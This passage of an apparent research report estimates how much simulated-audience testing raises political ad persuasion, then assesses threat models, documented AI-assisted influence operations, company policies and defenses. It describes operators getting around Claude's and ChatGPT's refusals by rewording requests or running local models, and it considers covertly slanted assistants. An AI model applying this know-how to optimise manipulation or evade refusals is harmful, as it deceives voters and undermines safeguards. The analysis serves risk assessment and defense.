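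An assistant could argue openly instead, but only users who tolerated this would stay, and they might mostly be people who already agreed. It is also unclear whether the effects of repeated open conversations would accumulate, or whether each conversation would mostly restore what had faded since the last. If the effects accumulated, fading would protect users much less than it does after a single conversation.

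A company in this position could test replies on its own users and measure what they said afterwards, so it would have little need for a simulated audience. It could also use records of those conversations to train a much better simulator than a campaign could build.

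## An estimate of the gain from the measured quantities

No experiment has measured how many votes a campaign gains by using a simulated audience to choose its ads. But researchers have measured the quantities that determine the gain, so we can combine them into an estimate, which is a new calculation and not the finding of any study. We use data on political ads for how much the effects of ads vary, but we rely on studies of other messages for how accurately simulated audiences rank them, because there seems to be no published figure for ads that all favor one candidate.

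### The expected effect of the top-ranked ad

Suppose a campaign has n draft ads whose true effects have mean μ and standard deviation τ. A simulator scores the drafts, and its scores have a correlation of ρ with the true effects. The campaign runs the ad with the highest score.

If scores and true effects together follow a bell curve, an ad that scores one standard deviation above average is, on average, only ρ standard deviations better than average in reality. The highest of n scores will typically be m(n) standard deviations above average, where m(n) is the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. So the expected effect of the chosen ad is

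μ + ρ · τ · m(n),

and its advantage over an average draft, as a share of that draft's effect, is

ρ · (τ/μ) · m(n).

The value of m(n) is 1.54 for 10 drafts, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Going from 10 drafts to 100 therefore raises the gain by 63%, and going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by only another 29%. A campaign would need almost 600 drafts to double the gain it gets from 10.

Hewitt and colleagues found that τ/μ averaged 0.51 in the Swayable archive. For ρ, GPT-4's record in megastudies gives 0.33 for outcomes in the field and 0.61 for survey answers, after correction for sampling error. These values produce the following gains over an average draft:

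| Ranking accuracy | 10 drafts | 100 drafts | 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 (field outcomes) | 26% | 42% | 55% |
| 0.61 (survey outcomes) | 48% | 78% | 101% |
| 1.00 (perfect) | 78% | 128% | 165% |

The top row is the better guide to votes, since voters see ads in the field, but its estimates are probably a little high. Among 2020 presidential ads in the same experiment, τ/μ was 0.39, which lowers the gain to 20% for 10 drafts and 32% for 100. A reasonable guess is that testing would increase persuasion by between a fifth and two-fifths for a campaign that would otherwise run an ordinary draft.

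Doubling an ad's effect by testing drafts on a simulated audience would take about 25 drafts with a perfect simulator, about 900 with an accuracy of 0.61, and hundreds of millions with an accuracy of 0.33.

These estimates are also averages over many campaigns, so a single campaign can do worse. With 10 drafts and an accuracy of 0.33, the chosen ad has about a 30% chance of being worse than the average draft. At an accuracy of 0.61, the chance is about 14%.

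The gain is smaller if the campaign already has good judges of messages. In the working paper behind the *Nature* article, pooled expert forecasts scored 0.27 and GPT-4 scored 0.41. With 10 drafts, choosing by GPT-4's forecasts instead of the experts' would add about 11% of an ordinary ad's effect, making the chosen ad 9% more persuasive than the experts' choice. The *Nature* article, which covers more megastudies, describes GPT-4 and the experts as comparable, so the advantage over a panel of experts may be close to zero. But few campaigns have such a panel. If their consultants do barely better than chance, as the practitioners who judged advocacy messages did, most of the 26% gain remains.

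### Where the formula can go wrong

The formula assumes, for convenience, that ads' effects follow a bell curve. Hewitt and colleagues estimated how widely the effects vary, but their data provide much less evidence about whether a few ads are far better than the rest. If such ads exist, searching through many drafts increases persuasion more than the formula predicts, provided that the simulator can identify them. An ad built on a damaging fact that voters don't know might be one, and there is some evidence that simulators underestimate the effects of messages of that kind.

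The drafts also have to be independent. A hundred drafts made up of ten ideas in ten wordings each would help little more than ten drafts, so the gain would be closer to 26% than 42%. A language model that repeats the same few arguments causes a similar problem. If half the variance in the drafts' effects comes from something they all share, the gain from 100 drafts falls from 42% to 30%.

Buyers should worry most about the assumption that the simulator is as accurate for the top-ranked messages as for the rest.

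Hullman and colleagues point out that rankings from language models carry coarser information than they seem to, and that only comparison with human data can show how much coarser. For example, a simulator that could only tell above-average ads from below-average ones would produce scores that correlate with the true effects at 0.80. A campaign using it would be choosing at random from the better half of its drafts, and would gain only 0.8 standard deviations on average, however many drafts it had. For 100 drafts, the formula would predict a gain of two standard deviations.

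The table also assumes a single round of choosing among finished ads, without rewriting them to raise their scores.

### Votes per dollar

If untested advertising wins one vote for every $200, as in Hewitt and colleagues' simulations, $1 million wins 5,000 votes. A gain of 26% adds about 1,300 votes and lowers the cost per vote to $159, while a gain of 48% adds about 2,400 and lowers it to $135. The vote totals depend on the $200 figure, but the percentages don't. If a vote costs $500 instead, $1 million wins 2,000 votes and the 26% gain adds only about 520.

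These totals also leave out the cost of producing the extra ads. At the $15,000 per ad that Hewitt and colleagues assume, filming nine extra ads leaves $135,000 less for airtime. A campaign with $1 million and an accuracy of 0.33 would then gain only about 450 votes from choosing among 10 ads. Five ads would be the best number, with a gain of about 620 votes. At an accuracy of 0.61, the best number is seven, and the gain is about 1,460 votes. Hewitt and colleagues' simulated campaign gained 1,581 votes on the same budget by testing its ads on people, even after paying the respondents.

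For filmed ads, a good simulator does about as well as a survey, but a mediocre one does much worse. With 100 text ads or unfilmed scripts, which cost almost nothing, an accuracy of 0.33 is enough to add about 2,100 votes.

### How many respondents a simulator replaces

A test on real people is also an imperfect ranking, because chance shifts each ad's result. If individual answers have a standard deviation of σ and N people see each ad, the correlation between measured and true effects is

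ρ = τ / √(τ² + σ²/N).

Solving for N gives the size of the human test that ranks ads as accurately as a given simulator:

N = (σ²/τ²) · ρ²/(1 − ρ²).

Suppose the ads' true effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and respondents' answers have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for party and earlier views. An accuracy of 0.33 then matches a test with about 200 respondents per ad, and 0.61 matches one with about 950. If the survey asks only a yes-or-no question, with no earlier questions to adjust for, the standard deviation of answers can reach 50 points, and matching those accuracies would then take about 1,200 and 5,900 respondents per ad.

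At $2.50 per respondent, testing 10 ads on 200 people each costs about $5,000, and testing them on 950 people each costs about $24,000. A campaign that would have paid for the larger test gains roughly 175 votes if it uses a simulator with an accuracy of 0.61 instead and spends the savings on airtime. The same simulator gains 2,400 votes for a campaign that would have tested nothing, so its value depends far more on what testing the campaign would otherwise have done than on small differences in accuracy.

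A campaign could also keep its human test and add the simulator. If their errors are unrelated, adding a simulator as informative as 950 respondents to a test of 950 people per ad would be equivalent to testing 1,900. Accuracy would rise from 0.61 to 0.74, and the gain over an average draft would rise from 48% to 58%, or about 500 more votes per $1 million. Bickley reports a benefit from combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts, which suggests that the errors partly differ, though those were people's forecasts and not their measured responses to a message.

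### When attitudes don't predict behavior

A simulator's accuracy is lower in ordinary life than in surveys, because a message's effect in a survey only partly predicts its effect in the field. If a simulator's scores correlate at 0.61 with the survey effects, and those correlate at 0.54 with the field effects, its accuracy in the field is about 0.61 × 0.54 = 0.33, as long as the two sets of errors are unrelated. GPT-4's field accuracy was also 0.33, so the table's row for that figure already includes some of this loss and doesn't need to be reduced again.

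The loss could be much greater. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used three inexpensive models to simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on 11 climate interventions. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and a form of pro-environmental action.

Among the real participants, how much an intervention changed beliefs had almost no relation to how much it changed action (a correlation of −0.03). The correlation between effects on policy support and effects on action was −0.15. With only 11 interventions, true correlations of around 0.5 are still possible. But if the true correlation between effects on belief and action is near zero, a simulator that perfectly ranks messages by their effect on belief is useless to someone who wants action.

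Asking the simulator directly about action may not help. When Li and Ji had a GPT model reason from values to beliefs to behavior, its predicted effects on belief and action correlated at 0.82, so its ranking for action was mostly the same as its ranking for belief.

They also rewrote three of the interventions to see which changes affected the predictions. Reversing the argument in a message about the scientific consensus lowered the predicted effect on belief by 4.5 points, as it should, but lowered the predicted effect on action by only 1.3 points. Weakening the argument without reversing it raised the predicted effect on action by 3.5 points.

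Their results also show why a buyer can't infer ρ from how lifelike a simulator's answers are. Giving the models examples from similar respondents brought the simulated answers closest to those of real individuals, but made the predicted treatment effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. In the worst case, Claude 3 Haiku's average error on the effects on action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. These are errors in the size of the effects, which need not change their ranking, and the models were far weaker than those a campaign could use now. Still, a vendor that tunes its simulated voters to sound more like real ones could make them worse at predicting a message's effect.

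### What would raise or lower the estimate

The table starts from 10 drafts, an accuracy of 0.33 and a τ/μ of 0.51, and changes one thing at a time:

| Change | Accuracy | τ/μ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.51 | 26% |
| Ads as alike as those for president in 2020 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 20% |
| Ads as alike as those in other 2020 races | 0.33 | 0.31 | 16% |
| Survey accuracy of 0.61, transfer of 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 35% |
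| Survey accuracy of 0.61, transfer of 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 9% |
| Training on behavior doubles accuracy | 0.66 | 0.51 | 52% |

The transfer of 0.73 comes from Coppock and Green's comparison of laboratory and field experiments, and the transfer of 0.18 comes from the petition experiment that compared eight strategies. The difference between these values affects the estimated gain more than any plausible change in the number of drafts.

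Doubled accuracy is optimistic, but Jung and An's headline tests give it some support. Although they didn't have Claude Opus 5.5 rank whole sets of headlines, a simple word-count classifier that did slightly worse than Opus on pairs found the best of about four headlines 33.7% of the time. That corresponds to a correlation of a little over 0.2. Their grounded models reached about 0.5, but no campaign has comparable records of votes to ground a model in.

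Commercial A/B tests seem to suggest a still larger gain. Benomar and Perelli correctly predicted the direction of 75% to 80% of effects, which would imply an accuracy of 0.7 to 0.8 if positive and negative results were equally common. But with 40 tests, a score of 75% is compatible with an accuracy anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9.

A campaign can also gain by starting with better drafts, which raises μ. Chen and colleagues found a stable order among the models they tested in conversation: Claude models were generally the most persuasive, GPT and Gemini were about equal, and Grok was consistently the least persuasive. If switching to a better model makes every draft 26% more effective, the campaign gains as much as it would by using a simulator to choose among 10 drafts.

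The gains from better writing and from choosing among drafts can add up, but better drafts may also vary less, which would make choosing among them less useful. If the new writer's drafts are 26% better on average and vary by the same number of points as before, choosing among 10 of them still adds 26% of the old average effect. If they vary half as much, it adds 13%. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected something similar when their reward model increased the persuasiveness of commercial chatbots much less than that of open-source ones.

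## What the gain means for persuasion threat models

Testing messages on a simulated audience makes them perhaps a fifth to two-fifths more persuasive for a campaign that would otherwise run an untested draft. How worrying that is depends on who the sender is. Security analysts assess such risks using a threat model, which sets out who might cause harm (the actor), how (the means), to whom (the target) and with what result (the harm). They then consider marginal risk, which is how much more harm the same actor could do with a tool than without it.

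Marginal risk is like uplift, except that it measures added harm instead of added persuasion. If a health agency and an anti-vaccine group both use GPT-4's predictions to pick their most effective posts, they may get the same uplift, but only the anti-vaccine group adds to the risk. A simulator can also add to the risk without making any message more persuasive, because more groups may try to manipulate people if testing becomes cheaper, faster or easier to hide, or no longer requires staff who speak the language.

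### What four kinds of sender would gain

A simulator adds very little persuasion for a rich campaign that already tests its ads on people. The earlier estimate is that combining a good simulator with a good human test adds about 10% of an ordinary ad's effect. If that effect is 0.13 percentage points, Kalla and Broockman's figure for late campaign contact, the addition amounts to one more voter persuaded in about 7,700. The campaign may care more about speed, since a simulator could let it test an answer to an opponent's attack the same afternoon.

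A campaign with little money gains more per voter but reaches fewer voters. Suppose it contacts 50,000 people and a simulator makes its message 26% more persuasive. In a general election, that adds about 17 votes. In a ballot-measure campaign, where Kalla and Broockman found an average effect of 3.2 points, it adds about 420, which could decide a local vote. This isn't a threat if the message is honest, but a group spreading a false rumor about a school bond would gain just as much.

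A covert foreign operation seems to have the most to gain from simulated audiences, because it can't openly hire a pollster to ask Moldovans which rumor about their president they find most believable. Testing the rumors on a simulated audience avoids the risk that a respondent will tell a journalist.

But covert operators have other ways to test. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a team, probably at a private Chinese company working for provincial governments, that planned to combine ordinary Facebook posts with paid ads and "iterative testing of topics, formats and audiences". A Russian operation in Latin America set up a fake research organization whose local employees apparently did their research in good faith, without knowing who was behind it (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used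 ChatGPT*, 2026). Such an operation could probably recruit unwitting survey respondents too.

Simulators may also be least accurate in countries that a foreign operator can't survey, which is where it most needs them. Much of the evidence for GPT-4's accuracy comes from experiments on Americans, and without surveys the operator can't check whether the predictions hold in the target country. If accuracy were half as high, the gain would fall from 26% to 13%.

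A social media platform or AI company has the least need for a simulated public, because it can test messages on its own users. If an AI assistant with 100 million users covertly moved them by one point on some issue, it would change a million minds. One point is roughly the estimate from the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, which couldn't rule out zero. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model made commercial chatbots about 6% more persuasive. A similar system for choosing the assistant's replies would change about 60,000 more minds, so nearly all of the danger would come from control of the assistant.

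Simulation could still help such a company develop slanted replies in secret. To test the replies on users, engineers have to deploy them and record the results, and any of those engineers might object or tell others. A few people with a simulator could do the same work without changing the live product. This is speculative, but it gives a company reason to control who can train its models to persuade, as well as who can change what users see.

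For most senders, the savings from not paying real respondents are more certain than the gain in persuasion. A covert operator could spend those savings on more messages in more languages, but that does little good if nobody sees them.

### What covert operators have done with AI

The best-documented seller of AI propaganda is GoLaxy, a Beijing company with roots in the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In 2025 Goldstein and Benson of Vanderbilt University published an archive of its leaked internal files in *The GoLaxy Documents*. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reports that the company claimed to have a "Smart Propaganda System" that could follow public debates, target individual users and write content for them. The company also claimed to have profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress.

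GoLaxy denied building a bot network or working on elections. Former US officials told the Times that they had seen no evidence of GoLaxy operations in the United States, and the files don't show how well its campaigns elsewhere worked. Most of the dated documents are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, so they provide little evidence of what the company could do with current models.

The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) summarizes an analysis of GoLaxy's plans by Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei. GoLaxy planned to simulate the preferences, thinking and language of target audiences, and to create at least 100 virtual personas that could interact in Mandarin, Taiwanese and English. The personas seem to have been meant for talking to people, but if GoLaxy built them, it could also have them rate draft messages.

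GoLaxy had real data for choosing messages, having tracked 634,448 pieces of online content before Taiwan's January 2024 election. In December 2023, according to the Times, it recommended messages that would exploit divisions in Taiwanese opinion. The party that Beijing opposed kept the presidency but was weaker afterward, and experts disagree about whether the effort had any effect.

AI companies have since published many more cases. By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules, including networks engaged in scams and hacking as well as propaganda (OpenAI, 2025). Both OpenAI and Anthropic rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for content that stays in one community on one platform, to 6. The ratings in the table come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), two OpenAI reports, including *Disrupting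 malicious uses of our models* (2026), and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

| Operation | Main uses of AI | Category | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese posts about US tariffs and technology | Short comments, cartoons | 1 | OpenAI |
| About 70 fake news sites run by a French ad agency | Rewriting news in about 20 languages | 2 | Anthropic |
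| Turkish company's election platform for Malaysia | Voter targeting, running fake accounts | 2 | Anthropic |
| Rybar, a Russian propaganda network | Translating and writing posts | High 3 | OpenAI |
| Pro-Russian radio station in the Central African Republic | Scripts, posts, staff contracts | 4 | Anthropic |
| Russian front research center in Latin America | Internal reports | 5 | Bot Mutiny |

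The operation with the highest rating hardly used AI to write propaganda. Its operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and much of the center's published work was original research by its local staff. The radio station could already broadcast daily on FM. Across its cases, Anthropic found that most content drew little or no real engagement and the widest reach came through state media. The French agency published at least 8,913 articles, most of which got almost no visible response.

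Rybar's tweets come close to a natural experiment on audience size. An operator had ChatGPT write seven tweets in one batch, and OpenAI found six of them on different accounts. The most-seen tweet got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, about 2,600 times as many as the least-seen, which got 57 views from an account with 827 followers. By comparison, choosing among ten drafts with a simulator adds perhaps 26% to a message's effect. The tweets also had different wording, and views don't measure persuasion, but for an operator with 827 followers, the small audience is clearly a bigger problem than the choice of draft.

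Some sellers of influence may not care which message persuades, because a vendor that can impress its client with fake views has little reason to test its messages. Anthropic describes a setting in the Malaysian platform that specifies how many artificial views a target should receive, and a request for a million views on the prime minister's account.

One of Anthropic's cases resembles simulated testing. A China-based operator trying to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria had Claude play an Arabic-speaking expert and check deceptive messages for dialect, military terms and the target's psychology. Anthropic's account doesn't show whether the checks made the messages more effective. The operator was also trying to win over particular individuals, the task at which simulators have done worst.

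We can't tell from the published cases how common simulated testing is, because OpenAI and Anthropic see only what people do with their own models. OpenAI found that operators linked to Chinese law enforcement also ran DeepSeek and Qwen models on their own machines, where an American company would not see a simulated focus group. Anthropic also stopped some operations before they could build an audience, which partly explains their low reach.

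### Does mass persuasion stay hard?

Based on the field evidence, some researchers expect mass persuasion to remain difficult. In 2025 Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a substantially greater threat than existing campaign methods, mainly because few people choose to talk to them. James Mulvenon, who studies Chinese information operations, told the Times that such operations "are harder than they sound" and that there are few good examples of success.

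Goldstein and Benson disagree in a 2025 Salt Lake Tribune essay. They accept that earlier foreign operations probably had limited impact, but write that "Those days are over" and worry about AI-written propaganda that slips unnoticed into everyday conversations online. Chen and colleagues also became more worried in their 2026 paper, after newer chatbots beat a campaign ad. But those experiments measured what happens once someone is talking to a chatbot, so they don't address the 2025 paper's point about reach.

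The most common argument for concern is that a small effect can decide a close election. For a rough estimate of how often this would happen, suppose the margins in competitive races are spread evenly from a five-point loss to a five-point win, and a sender reaches every voter with a message that moves 0.13% of them to the sender's side. If simulated testing makes that message 26% more persuasive, the margin changes by another 0.07 points, which would change the result in about one race in 150. The true figure is probably much lower, because the sender's opponents also test their messages and no real sender reaches everyone.

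Still, a country holds many elections. At a rate of one in 150, a sender that tried to influence all of them might sometimes change a result, though it would almost always fail in any particular one.

The argument is much stronger for issues that voters know little about. With Kalla and Broockman's average effect for ballot measures, the same calculation gives about one contest in six. That estimate is too high for a real campaign, for the same reasons. But even a tenth of that rate would matter, and a small local vote may have no organized opposition and little press coverage. A threat model for simulated testing should therefore give more weight to obscure referendums than to presidential elections.

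Swarms of AI accounts might persuade people differently, because hundreds of accounts that seem to belong to unrelated people can make a rare opinion look common. Experiments that show people one message or one chatbot don't measure this effect. The climate experiment that Shao and colleagues simulated suggests that beliefs about what others think are fairly easy to change, though its effects on people's intentions were mostly small.

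But building convincing accounts is hard. Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, a report for the German Marshall Fund, notes that GoLaxy tried to avoid detection by giving each persona a single device, a stable internet address and a consistent time zone, which made it more expensive to run many personas. The company also struggled to create personas on Facebook and was short of money. When operators linked to Chinese law enforcement attacked the politician Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, they wrote in their own status report that platforms had removed almost 200 accounts within days. None of the YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views.

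Those who fear swarms can reply that we hear mostly about operations that got caught, and that AI keeps making personas cheaper. Ohlberg agrees that AI has lowered the barriers, but finds that fully autonomous systems still seem to be mostly in testing. We can't tell from the evidence how dangerous a competent swarm would be. But if its power comes from the number of accounts that seem to agree, testing the wording of their posts probably adds little.

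Fake accounts can also do harm without persuading anyone. Ohlberg describes networks that silence critics by reporting their posts in bulk or flooding a discussion at a sensitive moment. The operators linked to Chinese law enforcement also claimed to have spread a false report of a dissident's death, with a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone. A threat model limited to persuasion would leave out these tactics, though testing messages on a simulated audience would hardly help anyone carry them out.

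The argument from trusted assistants has the advantage that these assistants already have users. Chen and colleagues suggested in 2025 that chatbots will probably become more persuasive as users come to trust them. Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of covert persuasion had little effect, but people may use the same assistant for years, and nobody has tested persuasion over that long a period.

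### How companies and the EU treat the risk

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide what safeguards a powerful model needs before release. It tracks a risk there only if, among other things, the harm would be severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

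The evidence on simulated testing fits that decision fairly well. A 26% gain on a very small effect is hard to call severe. "Net new" is close in meaning to marginal risk, and campaigns were testing ads long before language models existed. The decision is harder to defend for a slanted assistant used by hundreds of millions of people, which has no real precedent.

By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, in a way that would reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Because it counts additional harm, this threshold is also a test of marginal risk.

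However, the threshold refers to changes that happen during people's interactions with the model. That covers a persuasive chatbot but may not cover a simulator, which never talks to the people it helps to persuade. A model could be a mediocre debater and still be good at predicting which of 100 posts will do the most damage, so a company that tests only conversations could miss this ability.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, defines harmful manipulation more broadly. It lists this as one of four risks that companies must assess in their most advanced models, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The definition includes enabling others to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting, so a simulator could fall under it. The code is voluntary,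 but OpenAI signed it, so it has agreed to assess a risk that it no longer tracks in its own framework.

### Which defenses would work

AI companies can train their models to refuse to help with manipulation. Anthropic tested its models before the 2026 midterms with 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. AI Productivity reports lower scores, 94% and 90%, on longer tests that imitated influence operations.

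Such tests work best when the harm is clear from the request itself, which may not be true of a request to predict reactions to anti-vaccine posts. In the larger of Chen and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the four chatbots agreed to argue their assigned side in every conversation. That is reasonable on a topic like the minimum wage, but it shows that a company can achieve little by refusing persuasion requests in general.

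Determined operators also get around refusals. When Claude refused parts of the Malaysian project, the operator negotiated milder wording and kept building. ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Takaichi, which apparently went ahead without its help. An operator could also run a simulator on its own machines, and Jung and An's results suggest that a very small model can be enough if trained on the right data.

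Refusals still slow an operator down, and may push it toward a worse model. A company can probably do more by looking at everything an account does. Scoring political posts is not suspicious by itself, but it is when the same account also invents journalists and hides where it connects from. Anthropic and OpenAI already ban accounts on this kind of evidence, and Anthropic shares what it finds with other companies.

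Limits on behavioral data would make grounded simulators harder to build, but the EU's rules on political ads are about aiming ads at individuals. Since October 2025, EU law has required explicit consent before anyone uses personal data to target political ads online, and Google and Meta have stopped selling political ads in the EU. Privacy law would barely have affected Jung and An, because they needed only the number of clicks on each headline and no information about who clicked.

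Restricting who can get the results of large numbers of message tests would be more useful. Platforms could check the identity of advertisers that run many political tests, as well as those that spend a lot, since a covert operator can test messages cheaply with small ads. Honest campaigns would lose some privacy, and the restriction wouldn't affect an operator that relies on a simulator without these test results.

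Platforms can also remove fake accounts, which limits an operation's reach however good its messages are. The documented cases suggest that this is the most valuable defense against covert operators, because most of them lack reach. According to the Times, though, the Trump administration has dismantled the teams at the State Department, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency that used to warn the public about foreign campaigns.

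Labels are less promising. In one of Chen and colleagues' 2025 experiments, a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it called itself an AI or a human. Disclosing that a chatbot is meant to persuade reduces its effect, but a covert operator won't disclose this voluntarily.

These defenses are hard to judge without knowing how persuasive the models are. Chen and colleagues criticize OpenAI for basing its "medium risk" persuasion rating for o1 mainly on people's judgments that the model's messages were persuasive. Such judgments rarely match what changes minds, so the true risk could be much higher or lower. Anthropic's test was better in this respect because it asked people for their opinion before and after they read an argument.

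Companies may want to save money by replacing those people with simulated ones, but the simulations could badly mislead them. For example, nobody knows whether the prosecutors that Wei and colleagues trained on a simulated juror would persuade a real one. An AI company could also afford far more easily than a campaign to compare a simulator's picks with randomly chosen drafts on a large sample of real people.
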